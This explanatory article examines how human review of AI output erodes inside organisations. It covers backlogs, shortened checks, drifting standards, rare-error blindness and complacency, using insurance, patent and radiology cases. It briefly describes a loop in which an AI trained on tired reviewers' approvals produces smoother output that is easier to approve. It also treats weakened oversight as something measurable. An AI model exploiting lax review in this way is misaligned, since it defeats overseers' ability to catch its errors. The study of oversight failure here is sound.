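# Feedback loops that erode human oversight of AI inside organisations over time

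## Human review of AI output as a system of stocks and feedback loops

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft reports, write software, answer customers and propose decisions, and they usually promise that people will check what it produces. Review is a person's check of an AI output or proposed action before it takes effect. It is one form of human oversight, which covers the ways people monitor, correct and stop automated systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from a person "on the loop", who watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and looks at aggregate results. Review puts a person in the loop, which is the strongest and slowest of these arrangements, but reviewers with many outputs to check tend to start approving them without proper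 scrutiny.

Human review of AI output can decline over months or years without anyone deciding that it should. Reviewers spend a little less time on each item, miss a few more errors and lose some practice, and each of these changes can worsen the others. System dynamics, the study of how accumulations and feedback loops produce behaviour over time, can be used to describe this decline and work out under what conditions it will stop.

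### The path of one output

American health insurers, for example, decide whether to pay for care either before the patient receives it (prior authorisation) or afterwards (claims review). According to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, 84% of the insurers in a survey of 93 companies use AI or machine learning for tasks such as these.

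An insurer might use an AI system to draft a decision on every claim, approving or refusing payment and giving a reason. Each draft joins a queue. A reviewer compares it with the patient's file and the terms of the policy, then approves it or returns it for correction. Approved decisions go out to patients, and usually nothing more happens, but some of them are wrong. An error that passes review is an escaped error, and the insurer does not know about it until a patient appeals, a doctor complains or an auditor happens to pick the case. Someone then has to reopen the file and repair the error, and the human time this takes is called rework.

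Many errors may never get that far. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers the private plans that many Americans choose in place of traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly serves older people. Insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. The success rate is not an error rate because, as KFF notes, the first request may have lacked a document, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But about 3.6 million refusals were never appealed, so the appeal statistics do not capture any errors among them.

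### Review on paper and review in substance

Organisations have people check AI output for several reasons. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list preventing harm, pursuing ethical priorities and complying with the law. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, add reputation and accountability, since an AI tool cannot bear legal duties and the organisation therefore needs a person who can overturn its output and answer for the result. Some American states also forbid insurers to refuse a claim based solely on an algorithm's output.

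Even if the signer has read nothing, a signature can satisfy a rule about who must sign, reassure customers and identify someone to hold responsible. Catching errors depends on what the reviewer does before signing, so an organisation can keep collecting signatures after losing most of the protection that review provides. Review is nominal when a person merely appears in the procedure, and substantive when that person could realistically notice a wrong output and stop it.

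*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives, and lacking just one can be enough. An insurance reviewer who has half an hour per claim but no access to the patient's file can check little more than the draft's grammar. A reviewer who has the file but must explain every returned draft to a supervisor with a weekly target has a reason to let doubtful cases through.

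The detection rate, the share of erroneous outputs that review catches, distinguishes substantive review from nominal review. Ordinary records show how many drafts reviewers approved and returned, but calculating the detection rate also requires knowing how many errors they missed. The detection rate can therefore fall even while the approval log remains complete. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a similar problem, "oversight saturation", in which the volume of AI activity erodes human scrutiny long before any visible failure. Tate and Yang heard from an industry panel that reviewers who could not keep up with AI-written documents sometimes had to "let it go", though this testimony does not show how common the practice is.

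### Stocks and flows in an insurance team

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the water in a bathtub. Inflows add to it, as the tap does, and outflows reduce it, as the drain does. The arithmetic is simple, but people do it badly. *System Dynamics Modeling* (Sterman, 2001) reports that graduate students at an elite business school averaged 46% when asked to draw the water level from graphs of the two flows.

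Two of the three stocks that matter most in the insurance team are the backlog of drafts and the reviewers' skill. The backlog is the easiest of the three to see. It grows as new drafts arrive and shrinks as reviewers finish them. Practice, training and news of past mistakes build skill, while disuse and the departure of experienced staff erode it, usually over months or years.

The remaining stock is undiscovered errors. Escaped errors flow in, and they flow out only when somebody finds them. Project managers have known a similar stock for decades, which Cooper (1993) calls "undiscovered rework". *The rework cycle* describes companies that call a project 90% complete when the real figure may be 70%, because part of the finished work will have to be done again. An insurer that counts cleared claims has a similar problem, since its count includes wrong decisions that will come back.

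### Loops, and why a harmful policy can look successful

Stocks affect what people do, which in turn changes the stocks. A balancing loop is a chain of causes of this sort that counteracts a change and pulls a quantity towards a goal. For example, when the insurance backlog grows, the supervisor asks for quicker checks, reviewers clear more drafts, and the backlog shrinks.

A reinforcing loop pushes a change further in the same direction. When reviewers check more quickly, more errors escape. The errors return as rework, which leaves fewer hours for checking, so the backlog grows and the supervisor again asks for quicker checks. Such a loop can also extend outside the organisation. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible one in which tired reviewers approve output too easily, a developer treats their approvals as a sign of quality when training the AI system, and the system then produces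 smoother output that is even easier to approve.

In the insurance team, the decision to shorten the check sets off both the balancing loop through the backlog and the reinforcing loop through rework. The balancing loop acts within days, while the reinforcing loop takes months. A small calculation with invented figures shows the effect of this difference in timing.

Suppose a team of ten reviewers has 300 hours a week, 30 for each person, to check drafts and repair errors. A thousand drafts arrive every week, and 5% of them contain an error. Reviewers spend 15 minutes on each draft, and at that pace they catch 40 of the 50 errors and miss ten. Assume also that every missed error comes to light exactly 26 weeks later and takes five hours to repair. Checking then takes 250 hours a week and repairs take 50, so the team keeps up.

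Now the insurer extends the AI system to another type of claim, and the weekly volume rises to 1,200 drafts. The backlog grows by 200 a week and reaches 2,000 after ten weeks. The supervisor cuts the check to ten minutes per draft, and reviewers then catch two thirds of the errors instead of four fifths.

| Per week | Before volume rose | Weeks 1–7 of ten-minute checks | Weeks 8–26 | Weeks 27–33 |
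|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts arriving | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Drafts cleared | 1,000 | about 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,050 |
| Errors caught | 40 | about 50 | 40 | 35 |
| Errors escaping | 10 | about 25 | 20 | about 18 |
| Escaped errors coming to light | 10 | 10 | 10 | about 25 |
| Hours of repair | 50 | 50 | 50 | about 125 |
| Backlog at end of period | none | none | none | about 1,000 |

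For half a year, the shorter check looks like a success to the supervisor. The backlog disappears within seven weeks, and from week 8 the team has about 50 hours a week to spare. Reviewers even catch more errors per week at first, because they check more drafts. Complaints stay at ten a week because they concern decisions made under the 15-minute check. Meanwhile, the stock of undiscovered errors grows from 260 to about 550. In week 27 the first of the new errors come back. Repairs jump to 125 hours, the team can no longer keep up with incoming drafts, and the backlog returns with the check already down to ten minutes. The supervisor may well shorten the check again, since that cleared the backlog the first time.

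Sterman regards this sequence as typical. Weak policies often help temporarily before the problem gets worse, while effective ones often make it worse first. People also look for causes close to their effects, so few would trace a backlog in week 27 to a decision made six months earlier. Delays of that length do occur. In a case the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023, it took seven months after a blood test for an outside doctor to overrule the insurer Cigna's refusal to pay for it.

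If a repair took one hour instead of five, however, the backlog in the example would not return. The supervisor's decision would then look sound by every measure of workload, but patients would still receive twice as many wrong decisions a week as before.

### What a simulation can establish

Jay Forrester developed system dynamics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s, drawing on the engineering theory of feedback control. Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, identifies Forrester's book *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) as the founding work of the field. A modeller writes down the stocks, the flows and the rules by which people respond to what they see, estimates the quantities from data or expert judgement, and uses a computer to calculate the consequences step by step.

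The computer is necessary because people can follow one loop intuitively but generally fail when several interact. Sterman's example is the Beer Distribution Game, a board game about a supply chain in which each player has one customer and one supplier. Players can learn the rules in 15 minutes, but their costs are on average ten times higher than the lowest possible.

Sterman also insists that simulations are "not tools to predict the future". A modeller can defend a conditional statement, such as that review will decline, or recover, if people respond to backlogs in a certain way and errors come back after a certain delay. Such a statement can show that a mechanism could produce a decline, but whether the mechanism operates in a particular insurer has to be measured. Reviewer skill is especially hard to model because organisations rarely have a number for it. Sterman argues for including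 such quantities anyway, because leaving them out assumes that their effect is zero, which is surely wrong. This is a good argument, but it means the modeller must try a range of guesses and check whether the conclusion still holds.

### Erosion and bad design

Feedback does not explain every empty review. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A conventional algorithm compared the diagnosis with a list of accepted tests and procedures, and doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patient's file. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and that reviewing each one by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal. The company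 called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

If Muney's description is right, no reviewer's attention faded at Cigna, because the designers had left the check out from the start. Erosion, by contrast, happens when a review that once caught a fair share of errors loses that ability over time through feedback from its own results.

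Healthy and eroded review look the same on a single afternoon, since both would show short checks and few returned drafts. Records over time can distinguish them, but they need careful interpretation. Reviewers get faster with experience and AI systems improve, so checks may become shorter and returned drafts fewer even when review is healthy. A fall in the share of errors that reviewers catch is much better evidence of erosion, but an organisation can measure it only if it knows where some of the errors are, for instance because it planted them.

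The two problems also need different remedies. A badly designed review needs a new design. An eroded review will probably erode again if its old checking time is restored but the loop that shortened it stays in place. One team can have both problems, because a review that starts with no spare hours is closer to its tipping point, the level beyond which a reinforcing loop overpowers the balancing ones and the review no longer recovers by itself.

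Six loops can drive erosion:

- A backlog shortens checks, and people come to regard the shorter check as normal.
- Reviewers who find few errors look less closely, and so find fewer.
- Workarounds keep the queue moving and hide the shortage of review time behind it.
- Repairs of escaped errors use up the hours that could have prevented new ones.
- Managers who judge by short-term output add to the load after each apparent success.
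- Reviewers who leave the work to AI lose the skill to judge it, and then depend on AI more.

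## How a backlog shortens checks and lowers the standard for a check

A team that checks every draft needs V × r hours a week, where V is the number of drafts per week and r is the hours it takes to check each one. If this exceeds C, the hours its reviewers have each week, a backlog grows. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that review becomes nominal when V × r persistently exceeds C. Naito's example of a rapid rise in volume is the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. To examine that many applications in a month with the same staff and no backlog, an office would have to cut the time it spends on each by almost two thirds.

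Hiring takes months, so in the short run reviewers usually have to choose between a longer queue and shorter checks. If they choose shorter checks for long enough, people may come to regard them as normal, and then the checks can stay short after the queue has gone.

### Why a busy reviewer checks less

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to work out how long a sensible reviewer would spend on an AI draft. In the model, drafts arrive at random and share one pool of human hours. Reviewers miss some errors, which come back to the same team as rework.

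Checking has diminishing returns. The chance that a reviewer still misses an error after r hours of checking is e^(−κr), where κ is the reviewer's skill. The full formula also allows for errors that no amount of checking would find. The insurance team in the earlier example fits this curve if κ is about 6.4 per hour. Of every 100 errors, the first five minutes of checking catch 42, the next five catch 24 and the five after that catch 14. A reviewer who is short of time therefore misses the fewest additional errors by cutting the last few minutes.

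Before checking a draft properly, the reviewer glances at it and estimates the chance π that it contains an error. A vague citation or an unusual request would raise the estimate. An escaped error costs K, which can include repairs, harm to a customer and legal trouble. An hour of checking costs θ, the congestion cost, because all the other drafts in the queue have to wait longer. The reviewer chooses r to make the sum of the two expected costs as small as possible:

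θr + Kπe^(−κr)

More checking is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected cost of an escaped error by more than it adds in delay. If a draft looks safe enough, even the first minute fails this test. The reviewer therefore approves a draft without checking it unless its risk exceeds the threshold

π* = θ/(κK)

and spends the following time on any draft above the threshold, where log is the natural logarithm:

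r = (1/κ) × log(κKπ/θ)

Putting this review time back into the survival formula gives the same remaining chance of error, π*, for every draft the reviewer checks. So when this threshold rises, reviewers skip more drafts and also leave more risk in the ones they check.

The state of the queue determines θ. Bartolucci and Vivo define it as the cost of the extra waiting that results when the average draft takes slightly more human time. With the standard formula for the average wait in a queue, this gives

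θ = wV³q / [2C(C − Vm)²]

Here w is the cost of keeping one draft waiting for an hour. A draft takes m hours of human time on average, including later repairs, and q is the average of the squares of each draft's hours, which is large if a few drafts take very long. C − Vm is the team's spare time. Because it is squared in the formula, halving it makes an hour of checking four times as costly, other things being equal.

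θ determines how long reviewers check, and their checking time in turn affects θ, so Bartolucci and Vivo look for a self-consistent value of θ. There can be several such values, and they report the smallest. The larger ones describe teams with longer queues and less checking, so a team with the same staff and the same work could in principle be in a good state or a bad one. A later section explains how rework can move a team from one state to the other.

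In Bartolucci and Vivo's main example, the volume of drafts stays the same but risky drafts become more common. The threshold rises from about 0.106 to 0.329, so reviewers who used to skip drafts with less than an 11% chance of error now skip those with less than a 33% chance. Bartolucci and Vivo report the congestion cost, the threshold, the share of hours in use and the average wait. The other figures in the table follow from their parameters, taking one unit of time as an hour.

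| | Usual drafts | Riskier drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance that a draft contains an error | 40% | 69% |
| Congestion cost θ | 0.426 | 1.316 |
| Threshold π* | 0.106 | 0.329 |
| Average check per draft | 32 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Detection rate | 77% | 54% |
| Average repair time per draft | 8 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Share of the team's hours in use | 50% | 62% |
| Average wait in the queue | 0.75 hours | 1.76 hours |

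Reviewers now spend a third less time on the average draft, although it is much more likely to be wrong. A draft with a 50% chance of containing an error used to get 46 minutes and now gets 13. But the team is busier, because repairs take more than three times as long as before.

The team could have kept its old threshold. It would then have caught about 85% of the errors in the riskier drafts and used 79% of its hours, but the average draft would have waited about 2.8 hours. Raising the threshold saves each draft about an hour in the queue and lets through three times as many errors. With the costs that Bartolucci and Vivo assume, this is the cheaper choice, so the decline in checking is rational for the reviewer. It does not require fatigue, complacency or any other bias. (Reviewers can also lose attention without time pressure, which is the subject of the next section.)

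However, this choice is rational only for a particular value of K. If an escaped error cost a third more than assumed, keeping the old threshold would have been cheaper. Reviewers and their managers may also leave out costs that fall on other people. Suppose patients appeal one in twenty wrong refusals, and their insurer counts only those. Its K is a twentieth of what it would be if it counted them all, so for the same θ its threshold is twenty times as high. The team could act sensibly by its own accounts and still give patients very little protection.

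Bartolucci and Vivo chose their parameters for illustration, and error rates of 40% and 69% are far above the 5% in the insurance example. The direction of the effect matters more than its size, though they note that even the direction is not guaranteed. They expect a heavier load to raise the threshold, but the shorter checks also change the load. Their model also treats all reviewers as one pool, while in practice the shortage is often among a few senior people.

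### When AI drafts relieve an overloaded team

Faster drafting is not enough to relieve an overloaded team. According to Bartolucci and Vivo, AI saves time only if review and expected rework together take less time than doing the task by hand. In the insurance example, each draft takes 15 minutes to check. One draft in a hundred contains an error that the check misses and that takes five hours to repair, which adds an average of three minutes per draft. AI therefore saves time only if deciding a claim by hand takes more than 18 minutes, however quickly the system drafts.

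To keep up, the team also has to use AI on enough of its claims. Suppose it has to decide 900 claims a week, and each takes 24 minutes by hand. That would take 360 hours, and the team has only 300. An AI draft saves six minutes per claim, so the team has to use AI on more than two thirds of them.

Even then, the queue may be longer than it would be for a fully manual team that could keep up. Bartolucci and Vivo compare manual work that takes an hour per task with AI-assisted work that takes 51 minutes on average. Each AI draft needs half an hour of checking, and 15% of them come back for a long repair that holds up everything behind it. If tasks arrive often enough to keep a manual team busy half the time, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes with manual work and 42 minutes with AI. In this example, AI shortens the wait only if the manual team would be busy more than about 76%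 of the time. A manager who looks only at the average time per task could therefore introduce AI to reduce a backlog and end up with a longer one.

The result of the test depends on who deals with the errors that reviewers miss. If patients, another department or next year's auditors do, the team's records will show a saving that the organisation as a whole may not have made.

### How a shorter check becomes the normal one

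In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers return to longer checks as soon as the pressure eases. Reviewers in a real organisation may not, because their review standard can fall. This standard is the amount of checking they regard as normal for one item, and it depends partly on what they have been doing recently.

*Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* (Oliva and Sterman, 2001) presents a system dynamics model of this kind of erosion, built on data from a large British bank's lending operation. *Tradeoffs in Responses to Work Pressure in the Service Industry* (Oliva, 2001) gives a less technical account. The bank had moved back-office work from its branches to central offices in 1990. The office in the study handled personal loans, credit cards and small business accounts for 20 branches in London's West End and was expected to process every order within 24 hours.

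With that deadline, the staff could not let a backlog build up. They could work harder, by taking fewer breaks or staying late, or spend less time on each order. Managers could also add capacity, but that took longer and cost more. Oliva estimated from the bank's records that staff met a 5% increase in work pressure by working 1.8% harder and cutting the time per order by 3.2%. In interviews, loan officers said they cared deeply about customer service, but 14 of the 15 admitted that under high pressure they put less effort into documenting transactions and selling additional products.

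Both responses are balancing loops because they clear orders and so reduce the pressure. Cutting the time per order also starts a reinforcing loop. Oliva argues that services lack an objective standard of quality, so employees, managers and customers adjust their expectations to past performance. The lower standard then leads employees to spend even less time per order, which lowers expectations again.

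The weekly changes can be too small to notice. Suppose pressure keeps checks 5% shorter than the current standard, and each week the standard moves a twentieth of the way towards their actual length. The standard then falls by 0.25% a week, which is about two seconds for a 15-minute check. After a year it has dropped by 12%, to just over 13 minutes.

Oliva tested the bank model with a permanent 10% increase in orders, starting in week 10. By week 15 the bank had added no capacity. Staff were working about 3% more and spending 5% less time on each order than the standard required, and the standard had already dropped by 2%. Capacity later caught up, but the standard did not return to its old level. In longer simulations it kept falling even after capacity matched demand.

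This is partly because people use the standard to judge whether they have enough staff. In the insurance example, checking 1,200 drafts a week for 15 minutes each takes 300 hours, and repairs would eventually take another 60. The team has only 300 hours, so the supervisor can make a case for two more reviewers. At ten minutes each, checking takes 200 hours and repairs would eventually take 100, which adds up to the 300 hours the team has. Once everyone accepts ten minutes as normal, the staffing plan no longer shows a shortage or a reason to hire anyone.

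Oliva's simulations show a modest 4% fall in the standard at one office over the period covered by the bank's data. The work that staff admitted to skipping was mostly paperwork and sales, so the study does not show that they caught fewer errors. It gives good reason to think a review standard can drift downwards under pressure, but how fast it drifts in AI review is unknown. The drift could be faster than at the bank, where customers may notice a hurried loan officer, because nobody outside the team sees a hurried check.

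Other workplaces respond to load differently. In *Load Effect on Service Times* (2018), Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues argue that no single response predominates, and they criticise Oliva and Sterman, among others, for building general models on only one or two mechanisms. Some of the studies they review found that service times rise with load. In one hospital study, workers sped up when busy but slowed down after long periods of overwork. In another, patients stayed longer as beds filled up, then left earlier as the hospital tried to free beds, and stayed longer again once occupancy passed 93%.

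Shorter checks can also be harmless for reasons other than reviewers gaining experience. Drivers at New York toll booths paid faster in heavy traffic because those who had waited in line were more likely to have their change ready.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Patent examination provides stronger evidence that less time weakens review. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) uses records of 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners at the United States Patent and Trademark Office. The office allots examiners hours for each application and cuts them by roughly 10 to 15% with each promotion. For a patent application in artificial intelligence, an examiner at federal pay grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours, while one at GS-14 gets 23.4.

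An examiner who cannot give reasons for rejecting an application has to grant it, so a shortage of time should lead to more patents. Frakes and Wasserman tested this by following the same examiners through their promotions. As the time allowed for each application fell by about half, examiners' grant rates rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the method of estimation. The average grant rate was 68%. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare. The patents they issued were probably worse, since owners generally renewed them less often and later patents cited them less.

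Promotion changes more than the time examiners have for each application. Senior examiners also have more experience, but Frakes and Wasserman found that grant rates jumped at promotion rather than simply climbing with years of service. At GS-14, they declined slightly in the years after the jump. Greater skill is also an unlikely explanation, because skill does not suddenly increase on the day of a promotion.

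A more serious alternative explanation is that examiners might become more lenient once they can sign off decisions without a colleague's approval. They gain this authority in two steps at the top of the scale. In an estimate that controls for years of experience, however, 5 points of the 10.8-point rise in the grant rate came before examiners had any of this authority. Loss of supervision could explain some of the later increase but not those first 5 points.

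Frakes and Wasserman did not check directly whether the additional patents were invalid. They assume that examiners with enough time decide correctly on average, and they use renewals and citations as indirect signs of quality. The examiners' hours also fell because of a rule, so the study supports the link between less time and weaker review but does not test whether a backlog reduces the time. Examiners with half the hours still rejected many applications, so their review was weaker but had not become a formality.

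Reviewers often find it easier to approve AI output than to return it. Approving a draft may take one click, while returning it requires an explanation, so a reviewer who runs out of time will tend to approve. If the draft is an insurer's refusal to pay, the patient then receives a decision that nobody has properly examined.

### Four minutes and 1.2 seconds at Cigna

In early 2022, the insurer Cigna's internal dashboards listed time targets for its reviewers, according to a 2024 ProPublica article. The targets were four minutes for a prior authorisation, two to five minutes for most drug requests and four and a half minutes for decisions on hospital discharge. Some medical directors, the doctors who make these decisions, objected that they could not do a good job in four minutes. Targets like these create throughput pressure even without a backlog, and a single target for all prior authorisations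 leaves little room to spend longer on doubtful ones.

The batch refusals described earlier, which took doctors an average of 1.2 seconds each, were a separate process. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that a batch of 50 took ten seconds. At the average pace, the 300,000 refusals over two months took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At four minutes each, they would have taken 20,000 hours, or two months' work for about 77 doctors at 30 hours a week. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared such cases.

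Cigna Healthcare (2023) replied that the software behind these refusals is not artificial intelligence. It said the review happens after treatment, so no patient is denied care, and covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The company said that most of the claims are paid automatically and that the refusals are less than 1% of all its claims. It added that doctors in its network should not bill patients for a payment refused in this way. The statement gives no figure of its own for the time doctors spend on a refusal.

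The case illustrates what happens when a careful check costs more than the item seems to be worth, though it is not an example of a standard that drifted, because the check on these refusals was probably missing from the start. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests themselves. Cigna had therefore paid many small claims without reviewing them. It added a test for nerve damage to the automatic list after estimating in 2014 that this would produce more than 17,800 additional refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. Doctors had not looked at the patient's file before the change and, by ProPublica's account, still did not afterwards. But the change shifted the burden of mistakes from Cigna, which had sometimes paid for unnecessary tests, to patients and their doctors, who now had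 to appeal when it wrongly refused to pay.

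## How finding few errors leads reviewers to look less closely

Reviewers can also stop looking closely when they have plenty of time. Suppose the insurance team clears its backlog and gets the extra staff it needs, and the AI system improves until only 2% of its drafts contain an error. A reviewer now reads about 50 drafts for each one that is wrong. After some months, the reviewer will probably trust the system more and read its drafts less carefully. Less careful reading turns up fewer errors, which makes the trust seem justified.

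This reinforcing loop can start whenever people judge the AI system by the errors they find in its work, even if they face no deadline or backlog.

### What the error count leaves out

If V outputs have an error rate of p, Vp of them are wrong. Reviewers with a detection rate of d find Vpd of these errors and miss Vp(1−d). Naito sets out both quantities and notes that an organisation observes and responds to only the errors its reviewers find.

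Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs with an error rate of 2%. Naito cites a study that found similar rates in clinical summaries written by language models, of which 1.47% contained invented material and 3.45% left something out. The table shows what happens if reviewers begin to catch 40% of the errors instead of 80%, and compares this with a real improvement in the AI system.

| | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Detection rate | Errors found | Errors escaping |
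|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| Reviewers look less closely | 20 | 40% | 8 | 12 |
| The AI system improves | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |

In both cases the number of errors found drops from 16 to 8, so the AI system appears to have become twice as good. But the number of errors that escape review triples in one case and halves in the other. The number of errors found depends only on the product of p and d, so no amount of this data can show whether the AI system got better or the review got worse.

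Appeals could reveal the rise from 4 to 12 escaped errors, but if patients appeal one wrong refusal in twenty, the rise adds less than one appeal per 1,000 decisions, and that appeal may arrive months later. Deliberately planting errors for reviewers to catch would reveal the rise sooner.

### How far the loop can run

The formulas in the previous section give an idea of how much damage this mistake can do. Under those formulas, reviewers who put a draft's chance of error at π check until it falls to the threshold π*, so they catch a share 1 − π*/π of the errors. Suppose that all drafts look equally risky, and that each month reviewers take π to be the share of drafts in which they found an error the month before. That share is pd, so their next estimate is

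p × (1 − π*/π)

Suppose the true error rate, p, is 2% and the threshold below which reviewers stop checking, π*, is 0.6%. Reviewers who start with the correct estimate catch 70% of the errors. They find 14 in 1,000 drafts and conclude that the error rate is 1.4%. The next month they check less, catch 57% and find 11. In the following months they find about 10, then 7, then 4. Their estimate is then below the threshold, so they stop checking. After that they miss all 20 errors in every 1,000 drafts and record none.

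The loop does not always run this far. The estimate stops changing when π = p(1 − π*/π), which rearranges to

π² − pπ + pπ* = 0

This equation has a solution only if p is at least four times π*. With a π* of 0.4%, reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the first month, and the share they catch eventually levels off at about 72%.

An improvement in the AI system can upset this balance. If its error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, p is less than four times π*, and reviewers stop checking within a year. If they had known the true error rate, they would still have caught 73% of the errors. Although the new system is more accurate, 15 errors per 1,000 drafts now escape review, up from five or six.

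Real reviewers are unlikely to be this naive. A reviewer who hears about some of the escaped errors will raise the estimate and keep checking for longer. The example also holds the congestion cost θ fixed, although lighter checking shortens the queue and so lowers θ.

Checking less when errors are rare is sensible if the reviewer's estimate of the error rate is accurate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests this response on AI reviewers, because an experimenter can easily set the error rate and tell them what it is. The reviewer, a version of the AI model Claude, could check an AI draft by looking up lines of a company's financial statement. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking every line saved time only at error rates above 4.5%. Across 120 reviews in which Claude was told the true error rate, halving the rate reduced average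 lookups by about 1.5. In almost every review, Claude checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near the break-even rate.

The experiment provides little evidence about how people behave, but it shows how much can depend on the stated rate. In the second row of the table above, an organisation that took the rate from its own review records would state 0.8%, when the true rate is 2%.

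### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of the reviewer's task, in which people search images for a target that is usually absent. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* credits Wolfe and colleagues with the first experiment of this kind. People missed the target 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the images, and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them. Time pressure does not explain such results, since people also miss rare targets more often when they can look at each image for as long as they like.

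People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling them from everything else (lower sensitivity), or because they require more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, measures the two separately. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity did not change significantly.

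An insurance reviewer who has adopted a stricter criterion for flagging errors might notice an odd date in a draft and decide that it is probably fine. People also raise fewer false alarms under a stricter criterion, so the change can feel like better judgement.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect among radiologists at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 breast scans, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service. Even with these additions, about 1% of all scans showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed only 12%. Of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, seven were found by all six readers and each of the other eight by at least one.

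The clinic and the laboratory differed in how common cancer was, but the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because the radiologists should have cared more about patients they believed to be real. They could not run the ideal experiment, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory version with rare cancers would require reading thousands of healthy scans.

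Experience does not seem to protect people, as Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices. Adding more people does not always help either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested people who label data for AI systems that detect rare events. In one study, individuals missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items. Combining several people's judgements reduced misses in almost every other condition but not in this one, presumably because most of the group made the same mistake.

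The effect may be smaller in AI review for several reasons. The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right, because they kept hearing that "no target" was correct. Caruso and colleagues think laboratory studies may overstate the problem in workplaces where such feedback is slow or absent. In contrast, without feedback, people in some classification tasks begin to count more things as targets when real ones become rare. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign that journals published the striking results and left out the others. Checking a draft against a patient's file is also a different task from searching an image.

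The breast-screening result is still hard to dismiss. Radiologists missed two and a half times as many cancers in the clinic as in the laboratory, even though radiologists in a screening service do not find out after each scan whether they were right.

### Complacency about a reliable machine

Automation complacency is a related failure that researchers first studied in aviation. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performs worse as a result. Checking a reliable system less often may be right, so it counts as complacency only when the checks are too few for the remaining risk. Someone who knows only the errors already found cannot tell when that is the case.

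Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions but missed some. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it had missed. A steady record may therefore lower attention even if it is mediocre, though other experiments have found more complacency with highly reliable systems.

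When the participants only had to watch for malfunctions, they noticed them very well, however reliable the routine was. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, also finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete for a person's attention. A reviewer with no other tasks may therefore be less prone to complacency, but the rare-target experiments suggest that they would still miss a larger share of errors as errors became rarer.

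Many people who check AI output have competing tasks. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps, have to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions and foreseeing the consequences. Better AI can make this divided attention harder to manage. Naito cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

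### When a skipped check does no visible harm

An organisation can draw the same false conclusion as an individual reviewer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart soon after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets on several earlier shuttle flights, although the design allowed for no such damage. Engineers investigated each time and found reasons to regard the risk as acceptable, and the shuttle kept coming back safely. They came to expect damage that they had once treated as a warning. Vaughan argues that the people involved were mostly following their organisation's rules and norms, and so did not see themselves as taking a reckless risk.

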